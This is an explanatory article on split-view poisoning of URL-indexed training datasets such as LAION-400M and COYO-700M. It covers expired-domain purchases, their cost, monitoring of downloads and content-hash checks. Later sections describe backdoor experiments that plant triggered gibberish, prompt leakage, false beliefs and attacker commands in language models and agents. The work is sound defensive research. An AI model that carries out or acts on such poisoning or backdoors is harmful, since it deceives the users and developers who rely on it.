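# Content integrity checks against split-view poisoning through expired domains and changed URLs

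## What is a dataset made of web addresses, and why can its content change?

Split-view poisoning is an attack on machine-learning training data. It targets datasets that are published as lists of web addresses instead of files, so each user has to download the files separately. Whoever controls an address when a user downloads from it decides what that user receives, which may differ from what the publisher saw. Content integrity checks counter this by comparing the new file with a record of the old one, or by looking for signs that the address has changed owners.

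The attack is one form of data poisoning. A model learns its behaviour from examples, so a person who plants examples can change how it behaves. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other partner agencies, treats this as the root of the problem. The attacker may want the finished model to misread one particular photograph, or may want a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave whenever a chosen pattern appears in its input. Most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training set and studied the resulting damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), published by the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked how the attacker could gain that access.

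The size of these datasets helps an attacker who has placed a poisoned image in one. Knowing Machines' *models all the way* estimates that viewing every image in one such dataset for one second each would take 781 years of full-time work. Nobody does this, so a poisoned image does not have to look innocent.

### Two ways to publish web-scale data

The dataset in that calculation is LAION-5B, which the non-profit research organisation LAION released in March 2022. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on subsets of LAION-5B. It is a URL-indexed dataset, meaning a list of web addresses, in this case of 5.85 billion images, each with a caption. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how they started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted the address of each image and its alt-text, the short description that a web author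 attaches to a picture for screen readers and search engines. They then used about 300 small machines to download the pictures from the live web. To filter the results, they used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image and a text match. They kept English pairs with a similarity of at least 0.28 and all other pairs with at least 0.26, which removed about 90 per cent of the original 50 billion images.

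After that the team discarded the pictures. It published a table in which each row holds an identifier, the image's address, the caption, the width and height, the CLIP similarity, and two scores for the likelihood of sexual content and of a watermark. Users download the images themselves, and LAION recommends the free tool img2dataset for this. Schuhmann and colleagues estimate that downloading the whole collection takes seven days with ten machines. All the numbers in a row describe the picture the team saw. If another picture later appears at the same address, the row still carries the old similarity and safety scores, so a user who filters by them is relying on measurements of a picture that is no longer there.

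In a snapshot dataset, by contrast, the maintainer stores the content and distributes it. Examples include Wikipedia's dumps and Common Crawl itself, which publishes a new snapshot roughly every month. Two people who download the same Wikipedia dump a year apart get the same text, even if the articles have changed since. An attacker has to change the text before the maintainer copies it, which is a different attack (frontrunning poisoning) with a different remedy. Carlini and colleagues call datasets of web addresses "distributed" and snapshot datasets "centralized".

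Maintainers most readily cite storage as the reason for distributing addresses instead of images. Carlini and colleagues put the images behind LAION-5B at several hundred terabytes, whereas the addresses and captions take up about 800 gigabytes and fit on a single drive. In the datasheet for their paper, Schuhmann and colleagues write that they cannot guarantee the images will remain available and that the images are too large to archive. Size alone can hardly explain the choice, though, since Common Crawl publishes single snapshots of about 300 TiB.

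Copyright matters at least as much. LAION licenses its table freely but notes on the release page that the pictures remain under their own copyright. In *Questions, answered*, LAION describes its datasets as indexes to the internet and argues that European and German exceptions for text and data mining allow it to publish such links for research. It tells people who want their original picture removed that the dataset contains no picture to remove.

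The privacy argument for distributing addresses instead of images is the most awkward one for a defender. A person who finds a sensitive photograph of herself through the LAION-5B index can ask the website that hosts it to delete it, and new users of the dataset will then no longer receive it from that address. Schuhmann and colleagues present this as a way to withdraw consent. But a host who can remove an image from all later downloads can also replace it, which is what the attack requires. Distributing stored copies would prevent the host from doing either.

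### The assumption that fails

A little notation, close to that of Carlini and colleagues, makes the gap precise.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| url_i | the i-th address in the dataset |
| c_i | the caption or label that belongs to it |
| t_i | capture time, when the maintainer first collected the item |
| x_i | the content at url_i at capture time |
| t_i' | download time, when a user fetches the same address (later than t_i) |
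| x_i' | the content at url_i at download time |

The maintainer examined and filtered the pairs (x_i, c_i) but publishes the pairs (url_i, c_i). The user trains a model on the pairs (x_i', c_i) and assumes that x_i' = x_i for every i, which the format does not guarantee. Carlini and colleagues compare this mistake to confusing two kinds of pointer in the programming language C, one that always leads to the same place in memory and one that leads to a value that cannot change. The published index is like the first kind, since it fixes each URL but not the content found there.

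The delay between filtering and download begins before a dataset is published. The LAION team filtered its data between September 2021 and January 2022 and released the table on 31 March 2022, so the oldest entries were up to seven months old when users could first download them.

### Domain names are rented

The simplest way for a stranger to gain control of x_i' is through the domain name, the part of an address that identifies the site. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates the name into the numerical address of a server, which the holder of the name chooses. But the holder only rents the name. Gutterman (2018) explains in *Do You Have a Domain Name?*, a post on the blog of ICANN, the body that coordinates the system, that a registration typically lasts one to ten years, that a holder who does not renew it risks losing the name, and that ICANN has no authority to give it back.

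The process is slow and gives the holder several chances to keep the name. Under ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy*, the registrar (the company that sells registrations) must send a reminder about a month before expiry, another about a week before, and a third within five days after expiry if the name has not been renewed. The registrar may delete the registration at any time after expiry, but it must first interrupt the name's normal DNS entry, as far as the registry allows. If it deletes the name eight or more days after expiry, the interruption must cover at least the last eight days on which the holder can still renew. A 30-day redemption period follows the deletion, during which the name does not work but the former holder can still recover it. After that, anybody can register it. These rules apply to generic endings such as .com, though a few sponsored ones need not offer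 the redemption period. Country endings such as .de have their own policies.

All of the required reminders go to the holder. The policy does not require the registrar to warn third parties who rely on the name, such as the maintainer of a dataset with ten thousand links to the site. A user who downloads during the interruption sees a failed request or perhaps a page with renewal instructions, but once a new buyer has set up a server, users see a normal file.

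Encryption does not prevent this. Carlini and colleagues obtained valid certificates, the credentials a browser checks before it shows a secure connection, for the expired domains they bought for their measurements. A certificate ties a server only to the current holder of a domain name, not to the previous one. They also note that criminals already buy lapsed domains for their residual trust, which is the trust other systems still place in a name after its owner has lost it. Buyers have used the names of defunct banks, domains from which other websites still loaded program code, and domains used in people's old e-mail addresses.

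### Other ways in which content changes

Buying expired domains is the cheapest route for an attacker, who at 2023 prices could control 0.01 per cent of some large datasets for about $60 a year. Files also change for many other reasons, most of them routine. Site owners put a new photograph under the old file name, crop the existing one, or upload a sharper version. Often the site's software re-encodes or resizes the whole image library, which changes every file's bytes but leaves the visible content the same.

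A site can also change hands without its domain expiring, when the owner sells both. The buyer then controls the old addresses, just as the buyer of an expired domain would. Content can also change without a new owner. An intruder can break into the server and replace files. If the connection is unencrypted, someone on the network path can swap a file in transit, so that the downloader receives a false version while the site's copy stays the same. An attacker might also pressure the owner. Carlini and colleagues leave break-ins and network tampering out of their measurements because, they argue, these could only make the attack more successful.

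These different causes of change affect which check to use. Looking up who owns the domain can reveal a purchase but will miss an intruder who replaces files. Comparing the files catches every replacement, including an intruder's, but also flags every photo that has merely been re-encoded.

The basic tool for such a comparison is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's exact bytes. The hash function SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, while even a tiny change gives an unrelated one. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, for example, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody has found a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the maintainer recorded the hash of x_i at capture time, a user can compute the hash of x_i' and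 check whether the two files are identical. If they differ, the hashes don't show by how much, or whether anyone meant harm.

The original LAION-5B table had no column for a hash of the image. After Stanford researchers found links to child abuse images in the dataset in late 2023, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a revised version with 2,236 links removed, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, the revised version contains a hash of each image file and the address where LAION found it. It still does not include the images themselves.

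### What the attacker can and cannot do

Carlini and colleagues assume an adversary with little skill and little money who can change the content at a small set of the dataset's addresses. Every download from those addresses after the change returns his version for as long as he keeps control of them. He knows which addresses the dataset contains because the maintainer has published them, and he has no inside knowledge. He does not need to know when anyone will download the dataset, since the owner of a domain can wait.

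The attacker cannot alter a caption, because captions sit in the published table, and he cannot add or delete addresses. The maintainer and the downloader are both honest, and the maintainer gives every user the same table, which was not built from poisoned material. The attacker can therefore only put a wrong picture under a caption that somebody else wrote, but he can choose which captions to target. If he wants a model to mistake one kind of object for another, he can search the table for captions that name the second kind, see which of those images sit on domains for sale, and buy only those domains. If he has no such target, he can buy the domains that host the most images per dollar.

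The attack also depends on users not comparing what they download with what the maintainer collected. Carlini and colleagues considered this assumption realistic for nearly all modern web-scale datasets when they wrote. Content hashes are meant to let users make this comparison.

In an invented example, a bakery has a photograph of a loaf at bakery.example/rye.jpg, with the alt-text "fresh rye bread on a wooden table". In October 2021 (t_i), one of LAION's machines fetches the picture, x_i. CLIP gives the picture and its alt-text a similarity of 0.31, which is high enough for inclusion, so LAION adds the address, the caption and the scores to the table and discards the picture. In May 2022, two months after the release, a first research group downloads the dataset and gets the photograph of the loaf.

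The bakery closes that summer, and its owner ignores the reminders to renew its domain. The registration expires on 1 October, the registrar deletes it on 20 October, and the redemption period ends by late November. An attacker who has been checking the table for lapsed domains then registers the name and rents a server. He cannot change the caption, but he puts his own picture at the same path, /rye.jpg.

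In June 2023 (t_i') a second group runs img2dataset on the same table. The tool requests the address and receives a valid image, x_i', which it resizes and stores next to the words "fresh rye bread on a wooden table". No error message appears. The table has not changed since its release, and both groups will write in their papers that they trained on LAION-5B.

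## How much of a dataset can be taken over by buying expired domains?

To repeat the bakery trick on a useful scale, an attacker needs expired domains that are available to buy and host enough of a dataset's images to justify the price. Carlini and colleagues counted such domains in 2022 and priced them in July 2023. They estimated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01 per cent of the images in either LAION-400M, LAION's earlier collection of about 400 million image addresses, or COYO-700M, a similar collection from the Korean company Kakao Brain. Nobody appears to have repeated the whole measurement since, though several later crawls partly show how such addresses change over time.

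### From a list of domains to a price

The team first ran nslookup, a standard program for querying the DNS, on every domain name in each dataset. They did this from two data centres in different regions, in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups returned NXDOMAIN, the reply that no such name exists. Repeating the lookups reduces false positives. A fault at one data centre would not affect the other, and a holder who let a name lapse in May but recovered it in the redemption period would normally have it working again by August. The rule also excludes any domain that lapsed between the two rounds, so it tends to undercount expired domains.

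The team limited itself to 500 lookups a second out of courtesy. At that rate, checking all 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M for expired ones takes only a little over three hours.

An expired domain is not always for sale. It may still be in its redemption period, or a squatter (someone who registers names to resell them) may hold it without running a server. Carlini and colleagues therefore called a domain buyable only if it was expired and at least one registrar offered it for sale in August 2022. They excluded squatter-owned names that some registrars advertise, because buying from a squatter tends to be slow and expensive.

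The last step was to calculate how much of the dataset an attacker could control with a given budget. Suppose domain d hosts n_d of the dataset's N images and costs p_d a year. The team sorted the domains by n_d / p_d, the number of images per dollar, and hypothetically bought from the top of the list until the money ran out. The attacker's share of the dataset is the sum of n_d over the purchased domains, divided by N. With $35, for instance, the attacker would buy a $15 domain with 9,000 images (600 per dollar) and a $20 domain with 2,000 (100 per dollar), but not a $10 domain with 500 (50 per dollar).

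The team checked prices for only the top 10,000 domains in each dataset. The published shares leave out cheap domains further down the list, so they are lower bounds.

### What $1,000 would have bought

The five datasets in the table below cover the range of dataset ages. PubFig and FaceScrub contain celebrity photographs labelled with the person's name. CC3M is Google's Conceptual Captions, which pairs web images with captions taken from their alt-text. The last column is the buyable share multiplied by the dataset's size.

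| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Buyable images (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | ≥ 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | ≥ 0.61% | 610 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | ≥ 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | ≥ 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | ≥ 0.10% | 747,000 |

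For $60 or less, an attacker can take over 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M's 408 million entries, or 40,800 images. That is about forty times the 1,000 images that Carlini and colleagues later replaced when they tested the effect on a trained model. At this scale, the attacker gets at least 680 images per dollar. The price per image then rises, because the attacker buys the domains with the most images per dollar first. On the table's lower bound, $1,000 buys an average of 204 images per dollar.

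The same percentage means very little for a small dataset. In PubFig, 0.01 per cent is six photographs.

Older datasets are more exposed because every year some domain holders forget to renew, close their business or lose interest, while the list of addresses stays the same. Averaged over the years between release and the 2022 lookups, the expired share grew by a little over half a percentage point a year in both PubFig and FaceScrub, but by only about a quarter of a point in CC3M. Age doesn't explain all of the variation, since COYO-700M, the youngest dataset in the table, had a larger expired share than CC3M. The kind of site must matter too, because a news agency renews its domain more reliably than a hobbyist does.

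The paper's text and table disagree on two points. According to the text, $1,000 buys between 0.02 and 0.79 per cent of each dataset, but the table's lower bounds for that budget run from 0.01 to 0.61 per cent. The range in the text seems to be left over from an earlier draft that assumed $10,000, so the table is safer to quote. The text also refers to ten datasets, while the table lists thirteen. The extra three date from 2023, after the paper's first release, so the 2022 lookups cannot have covered them, and the paper does not explain when the team checked them. They had between 0.09 and 0.24 per cent of their data on expired domains, which is consistent with their being newer.

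The $60 claim covers LAION-400M and COYO-700M in the abstract and every dataset in the body of the paper, while in the caption of the cost chart the price is only "often" that low. The abstract's version is the most reliable. For LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, the table shows only that $1,000 buys at least 0.01 per cent.

### Addresses that expiry does not expose

Most images in these datasets sat on domains that had not expired. In LAION-400M, more than 99 per cent did.

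Large platforms host much of the data that an attacker cannot take over by buying expired domains. In slides for a talk on the paper, Carlini and colleagues list 31 sample addresses from CC3M. Thirteen belong to four stock-photo agencies (Getty Images, Shutterstock, Alamy and 123RF), and another six belong to services that host other people's pictures, such as Tumblr, Pinterest and Blogspot. Several of the rest belong to newspapers and broadcasters. A sample this small proves little about the proportions, but it shows why an attacker cannot buy any domain he likes. Getty Images, for example, is not going to let its registration lapse, and no registrar will sell him its domain at an ordinary price.

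That leaves small independent sites, such as shops, clubs and personal blogs with their own domain names. One such site can still host thousands of images in a large dataset. Registrars typically charge $10 to $20 a year for an ordinary name, so $60 buys perhaps four. Each would have to host about 10,000 images for the total to reach 40,800.

Platforms carry a different risk. A blog at a subdomain such as name.blogspot.com has no registration of its own, and its images stay reachable only while the platform keeps the account. If a platform deleted the account and later gave the same user name to someone else, that person might be able to serve files at the old addresses. The DNS test cannot detect this because the platform's domain would still resolve normally. Carlini and colleagues did not measure this risk.

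### Exposed on the day of release

Downloading a dataset as soon as it appears might avoid the problem. The 2022 lookups cannot rule this out for most of the datasets, because those had already been public for months or years. People who downloaded CC3M in 2018 may well have received the original pictures.

Carlini and colleagues were writing their paper when Kakao Brain released COYO-700M on 30 August 2022. They ran the calculation on the new dataset the same day and found that domains costing less than $1,000 in total already hosted 0.1 per cent of its images, or about 747,000.

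The dataset was exposed because Kakao Brain took nearly a year to collect it, and domains kept expiring during the crawl. Nearly every domain on a one-year registration that the crawler visited in the first weeks came up for renewal before the release, and some holders did not pay. Those domains had time to lapse and return to the market before anyone could download the dataset.

Downloading early shortens the time between collection and download but cannot eliminate it when collection takes a year. It also gives an attacker less time to prepare, because he learns the addresses only on release day unless he can guess them from earlier datasets built from the same sources.

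### Who was still downloading?

Buying expired domains lets an attacker poison a dataset only if people still download the images from them, and many laboratories may instead reuse copies they made years ago. Carlini and colleagues therefore bought some of the expired domains and monitored the traffic to them.

For each of the ten datasets in the original study, the researchers bought six domains: the three buyable ones that hosted the most images, and three chosen at random. In a workshop talk, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini said his team controlled 0.01 per cent of each dataset. From August 2022, a simple server logged the time, full URL and headers of each request to these domains, along with a hash of the sender's IP address.

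The team's server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so downloaders received no poisoned data and saw only another dead link. The front page of each domain explained the research and offered to return the name to its former owner, but nobody got in touch.

About 15 million requests arrived each month, or roughly six per second. Most of these proved nothing about datasets, because search engines and other crawlers also visit old addresses. Carlini and colleagues counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it met two conditions within a given period:

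- **Recall:** it requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset's addresses that the team controlled, with at least one from each of the six domains.
- **Precision:** at least half of its requests to the team's domains were for addresses in that dataset.

The recall rule excludes visitors who come across only a few of the dataset's images, and the precision rule excludes crawlers that collect everything on a site, including those images. The CC3M figures show how much each rule removes in an average month.

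| Filter applied to CC3M traffic | IP addresses | Image requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,401 | 51,000 |
| Precision only | 2,007 | 43,000 |
| Recall only | 70 | 32,000 |
| Both | 64 | 28,000 |

The recall test accounts for nearly all the filtering. It removes 97 per cent of the IP addresses but keeps more than 60 per cent of the requests, as one would expect if a few machines were fetching the whole list and many others were fetching one or two images each. The 64 machines that pass both tests made about 440 requests each, which is reasonably close to the 330 images that make up 0.01 per cent of CC3M. The paper's main table lists only "at least 29" downloads a month for CC3M, and the paper does not explain the difference from 64.

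Two further signs suggest that these were real downloads. Most visitors to the Conceptual 12M images (a larger successor to CC3M) requested them in the order of the published index. That order is random, so a crawler following links would be unlikely to reproduce it. Also, 77 per cent of the traffic carried the browser label Firefox 72, an outdated version that img2dataset uses as its fixed label. In the logs, some users finished downloading within a few hours, while others needed several weeks, so parts of a single copy can be downloaded weeks apart.

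The team counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned. The paper gives the length of the study as twelve months in one place and six in another. Six months fits the total better, because the monthly minimums for the ten datasets (with the figure for Conceptual 12M taken from the slides) add up to 115 downloads a month, or 690 over six months and 1,380 over twelve.

The real number of affected users was probably higher than 800. The method assumes that each user downloads from one IP address, but LAION's time estimate for LAION-5B assumed ten machines. If each machine took a tenth of the list, none would reach 90 per cent, and the download would not be counted. The method also misses people who download only a subset. Carlini and colleagues found that people seldom download the billion-image collections whole and more often take smaller datasets drawn from them, such as LAION-Aesthetics,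 which consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. Those users would also have received the attacker's images if their subset included URLs he controlled.

An attacker therefore faces a trade-off between older datasets, which have more domain names for sale, and newer ones, which tend to have more users. The logs are not enough to determine what these users did with the images, or whether the resulting models were ever used outside the laboratory.

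### Figures since 2023

The closest thing to a repeat is an informal check by a GitHub user, lockfale (2023), in *what-is-a-falcon-anyway*, who ran nslookup on the domains of Conceptual Captions in October 2023. About halfway through the 112,843 names, 4,829 had come back as non-existent, or roughly 8.6 per cent of those checked. This figure isn't directly comparable with the much lower 1.04 per cent from 2022, because lockfale counted domains, while Carlini and colleagues counted the images on them, and a lapsed site is more likely to be a small one with few images. The README also doesn't mention any repeat lookups to rule out temporary faults.

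Lockfale's price list shows what an attacker pays when he cares about the captions. Lockfale looked for expired domains with pictures of birds, and lists both a price and an image count for six of them. Together these cost $88.20 and host 15 images, or nearly $6 per image. An attacker who buys the cheapest domains in CC3M, whatever their subject, gets 330 images for at most $60, which is 18 cents each or less. Choosing the subject thus made an image about thirty times as expensive in these few cases. The difference should be smaller in a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, since more captions would match.

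More recent evidence comes from people who were downloading datasets for other purposes. DataComp CommonPool is a URL-indexed dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from April 2023. *LEMoN* (2024), which introduces a method for finding wrong labels, reports that only 9.96 million of the 12.8 million images in DataComp's small version could be retrieved in November 2024, a loss of 22 per cent.

A failed download usually doesn't mean that the domain is available to buy. The site may have deleted the image or blocked the downloader while its owner kept paying for the domain. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports error counts that can roughly separate available domains from other failures. Its crawl had processed 371.8 million DataComp addresses by 3 April 2026, and about 24 per cent of them failed to download. For 10.9 million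 addresses, the error was that the DNS name was not known. That is 2.9 per cent of all the addresses and about one in eight of the failures.

That 2.9 per cent is higher than the expired share of any large dataset in 2022, as expected after three more years of missed renewals. But it is a looser measure, because an overloaded DNS server or a site that has retired one subdomain but kept its main name can produce the same error. The crawl also did not check whether any registrar would sell the names. The figure suggests that there is still a supply of lapsed domains, but it can't be used to update the $60 price.

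No one seems to have counted complete downloads again either. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) cites Hugging Face, which distributes CommonPool, for 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, including half a million in October 2024. These are downloads of the index, and nobody knows how many led to a full crawl of the images. Still, they show that interest in URL-indexed data continued after the monitoring study.

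Competition for expired names may have changed the market more than anything else. According to Compare the Cloud's *Expired Domains Have a Criminal Afterlife*, the security company Infoblox found that buyers re-register about 65,000 domains a day at the moment they expire, and that these made up nearly 20 per cent of all newly observed domains in the first half of 2026. The buyers want the visitors and incoming links a name already has. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* reports that one buyer used 405 domains to control malware, about four per cent of its holdings, which implies that it held some 10,000 domains.

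This competition could make a well-known name too expensive for a poisoner with $60. It probably matters less for the names that Carlini and colleagues had in mind, which had been unclaimed for months. It also means that every count described here can miss domains that have changed hands. Once a speculator registers a lapsed domain and sets up a server, the name resolves again and is no longer counted as expired, even though a stranger now controls every image address on it.

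## How little replaced content harms a model, and has the attack been seen?

An attacker who buys a domain controls some of a dataset's pictures, but this harms a model only if those pictures change what it learns. Carlini and colleagues tested this by training a model on LAION-400M after swapping some of its images for their own. A thousand copies of one picture, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, were often enough to make the model misread that picture. Experiments with language models suggest that a few hundred documents can plant a simple behaviour, while harder behaviours seem to need many more. Carlini and colleagues also searched for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack and found none, though the search had large gaps.

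### Poisoning with other people's captions

Researchers had poisoned image-text models before, but they used datasets of about 3 million images and assumed the attacker could also write the captions. An attacker who buys an expired domain cannot edit the captions, and the dataset is over a hundred times larger.

He can still use those captions because of the way CLIP-style models learn. Such a model has one part, f, that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and another, g, that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training raises the cosine similarity between each picture and its own caption, which means that the two vectors come to point in more nearly the same direction. It also lowers the similarity between the picture and the other captions in the batch. To classify a picture afterwards, a user supplies a list of labels and takes the closest one:

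predicted label = the label k with the highest cos(f(picture), g(label k))

If the same picture appears beside hundreds of captions about apples, training moves the picture's vector towards the vector for "apple". The attacker only needs to find enough such captions on domains that are for sale.

Carlini and colleagues chose ten classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in 1,000 categories. Each class name had to appear in the captions of at least 1,000 images on domains that could be bought cheaply. For "apple", they selected 1,000 such captions and paired them all with the same unrelated picture. They made the swaps only in their own copy of the dataset. The domains for all ten classes would have cost at most $1,000, or ten cents per image, far below the price of lockfale's bird pictures.

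A second attack targeted the safety filter that comes with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The filter compares a picture's vector with the vectors of a list of sexual and other unsafe concepts, and flags the picture if it is too close to one of them. The team took ten harmless pictures and paired copies of each with 1,000 captions that LAION's table marks as UNSAFE. An attacker can therefore use the dataset's safety labels to find suitable captions, but a user who drops the rows marked UNSAFE before downloading would never fetch these copies.

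Training CLIP is expensive, so the team ran all twenty attacks at once on a single model. They used OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, with the ViT-B-32 architecture. Training took 32 passes over the data on 16 A100 GPUs, in batches of 3,072 pairs. The twenty sets of copies totalled 20,000 images, about 0.005 per cent of the dataset. A copy of any one target picture appeared in roughly one batch in 133.

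The model gave six of the ten pictures the wrong label the team had chosen for them. The safety filter flagged nine of the ten harmless pictures, according to the paper's appendix. The main text gives the figure as "above 90%", which would mean all ten, so the appendix is probably right.

Ten targets in one training run are weak evidence for a success rate. Six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26 to 88 per cent, even before allowing for differences between training runs. The paper also gives results for only one number of copies, so it is unclear whether 100 copies would have worked or whether 5,000 would have flipped the other four pictures.

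The attack changes only how the model labels one chosen picture. The team did not try to make it mislabel every photograph of a person or object. The target label also has to be a common word, because an attacker would be unlikely to find 1,000 suitable captions for, say, a little-known politician on domains that were for sale. The team used identical copies of the picture, so a search of the downloaded images for exact duplicates would have found them. Slightly different versions would pass such a search, but the experiment did not test whether they work as well.

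### How much poisoned text does a language model need?

The experiments on language models start with poison already in the training data and measure how much an attacker needs, regardless of how the poison got there. Most count it in documents or in tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a model reads.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, wanted to know whether poison in pretraining, the long first stage on web text, would survive post-training, the later stage that turns the model into a chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens. After post-training on clean conversations, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect:

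- **Gibberish:** when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt, poisoned models answered with nonsense, in some cases every time. Without the trigger, the team could not distinguish them from clean models on the same measure.
- **Prompt theft:** the trigger made the model repeat its own instructions. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack.
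- **False beliefs:** with no trigger at all, models came to favour one product over a rival or one wrong fact over the right one.

The failed attack was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Post-training removed that behaviour, but the trigger still often made the model's answers incoherent.

Zhang and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison for the gibberish attack, the most potent of the four. The attack worked about as well at 0.01 per cent, and its effect was still clearly visible at 0.001 per cent, or a million tokens, but not at 0.0001 per cent. All their models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the results could not show whether the share or the absolute amount of poison mattered. Developers train larger models on more text, so if the share mattered, an attacker would have to plant more poison for every new generation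 of models.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) designed the experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* to separate the two. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models with half and with double the number of tokens. For each of these eight set-ups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The planted behaviour was again to output gibberish after a trigger.

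The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the backdoor became effective at a similar point in training regardless of size. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of 50 as a success, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

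The team found the same dependence on the count when they tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming the training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point. They also found it in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The two papers' results are closer in token counts than in percentages. Zhang and colleagues found that it took between 100,000 and a million poisoned tokens to make a model produce gibberish, and Souly and colleagues found that it took between about 170,000 and 420,000.

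### What the figure of 250 leaves out

Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant, and few attackers would have much use for it. Souly and colleagues write that more complex behaviours may need more poison. They also measured the gibberish backdoor straight after pretraining, without the post-training that every commercial chatbot goes through. When they continued training the German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

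Later work supports that suspicion. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a command-line agent (a model that operates a computer by typing commands) run an attacker's command when it saw a trigger. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, followed by full post-training. An attack counted as successful on a prompt if the agent gave the command in at least one of 32 attempts. With 0.1 per cent poisoned data, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7 per cent of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary file path, but on only 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string of characters.

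Hu and colleagues tested smaller amounts of poison only with the rare string, and only once at each level. At 0.0005 per cent poison, the agent gave the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 0.8 per cent at twenty times as much poison, so these two results are mostly noise.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | 100 billion | 1 million | 0.001% | Survived post-training |
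| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 12 billion | 420,000 | 0.0035% | Worked; no post-training |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 260 billion | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Worked; no post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a command | 100 billion | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts, in 32 attempts each |

The last row represents 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, but its documents were much shorter, so the amount of text was similar. That amount reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments but had almost no effect in the last row. Part of the difference must come from post-training, but these experiments do not show how much.

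Dilution still matters. In the fine-tuning experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), extra clean data weakened the effect of 500 poisoned examples. With 1,500, the highest rate in each run stayed between 42 and 62 per cent even after the clean data reached 400,000 examples. A fixed count of poisoned examples may therefore be a good rule only above some minimum, and nobody can yet predict that minimum for a new behaviour.

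The papers also disagree on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size in every configuration they tested. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found nearly the reverse when they planted preferences for one company over another. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the effect after fine-tuning on clean conversations, while the two largest (709 million and 1.3 billion) kept less than 15 per cent. All of these models are tiny by commercial standards, so neither trend can safely be extended to frontier models.

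Graf and colleagues also simulated planting text in comments on other people's web pages, and estimated that about 0.13 per cent of attempts would reach a training set. At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents. Most pages have no comment section, and the usual quality filters remove most of the comments that a crawler collects. An attacker who buys a domain listed in a published dataset avoids most of these losses, because the maintainer has already filtered the old content and listed the address. The replacement content has to pass only the filters that users run after downloading.

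An integrity check that catches nearly all replaced images could still miss enough to harm a model. The $60 purchase in LAION-400M gave an attacker 40,800 images. If a check caught 97 per cent of them, more than 1,200 would remain, and 1,000 copies were enough for most of the targets in the OpenCLIP experiment. This is a worst case, because the attacker would still need suitable captions on the images that got through.

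### The search for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues thought it plausible that somebody had already tried this, since the opportunity had existed for years. They looked for domains that had changed owners, according to public registration records, and whose images had changed since the dataset's release. To detect changed images, they compared either exact hashes or CLIP vectors. The vector comparison ignores small edits that would change a hash, but it may miss a picture designed to resemble the original.

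The researchers had the original CC3M images and checked every domain that hosted more than ten of them. The vector comparison found one domain that matched the signature. It belonged to a squatter whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. The squatter was not trying to harm a model, but people who downloaded CC3M after the purchase may have stored the advertisement with the original image's caption. The hash comparison flagged two more domains, but both were false alarms. Their registrations had lapsed, but the original owners still held them and had only re-encoded the images.

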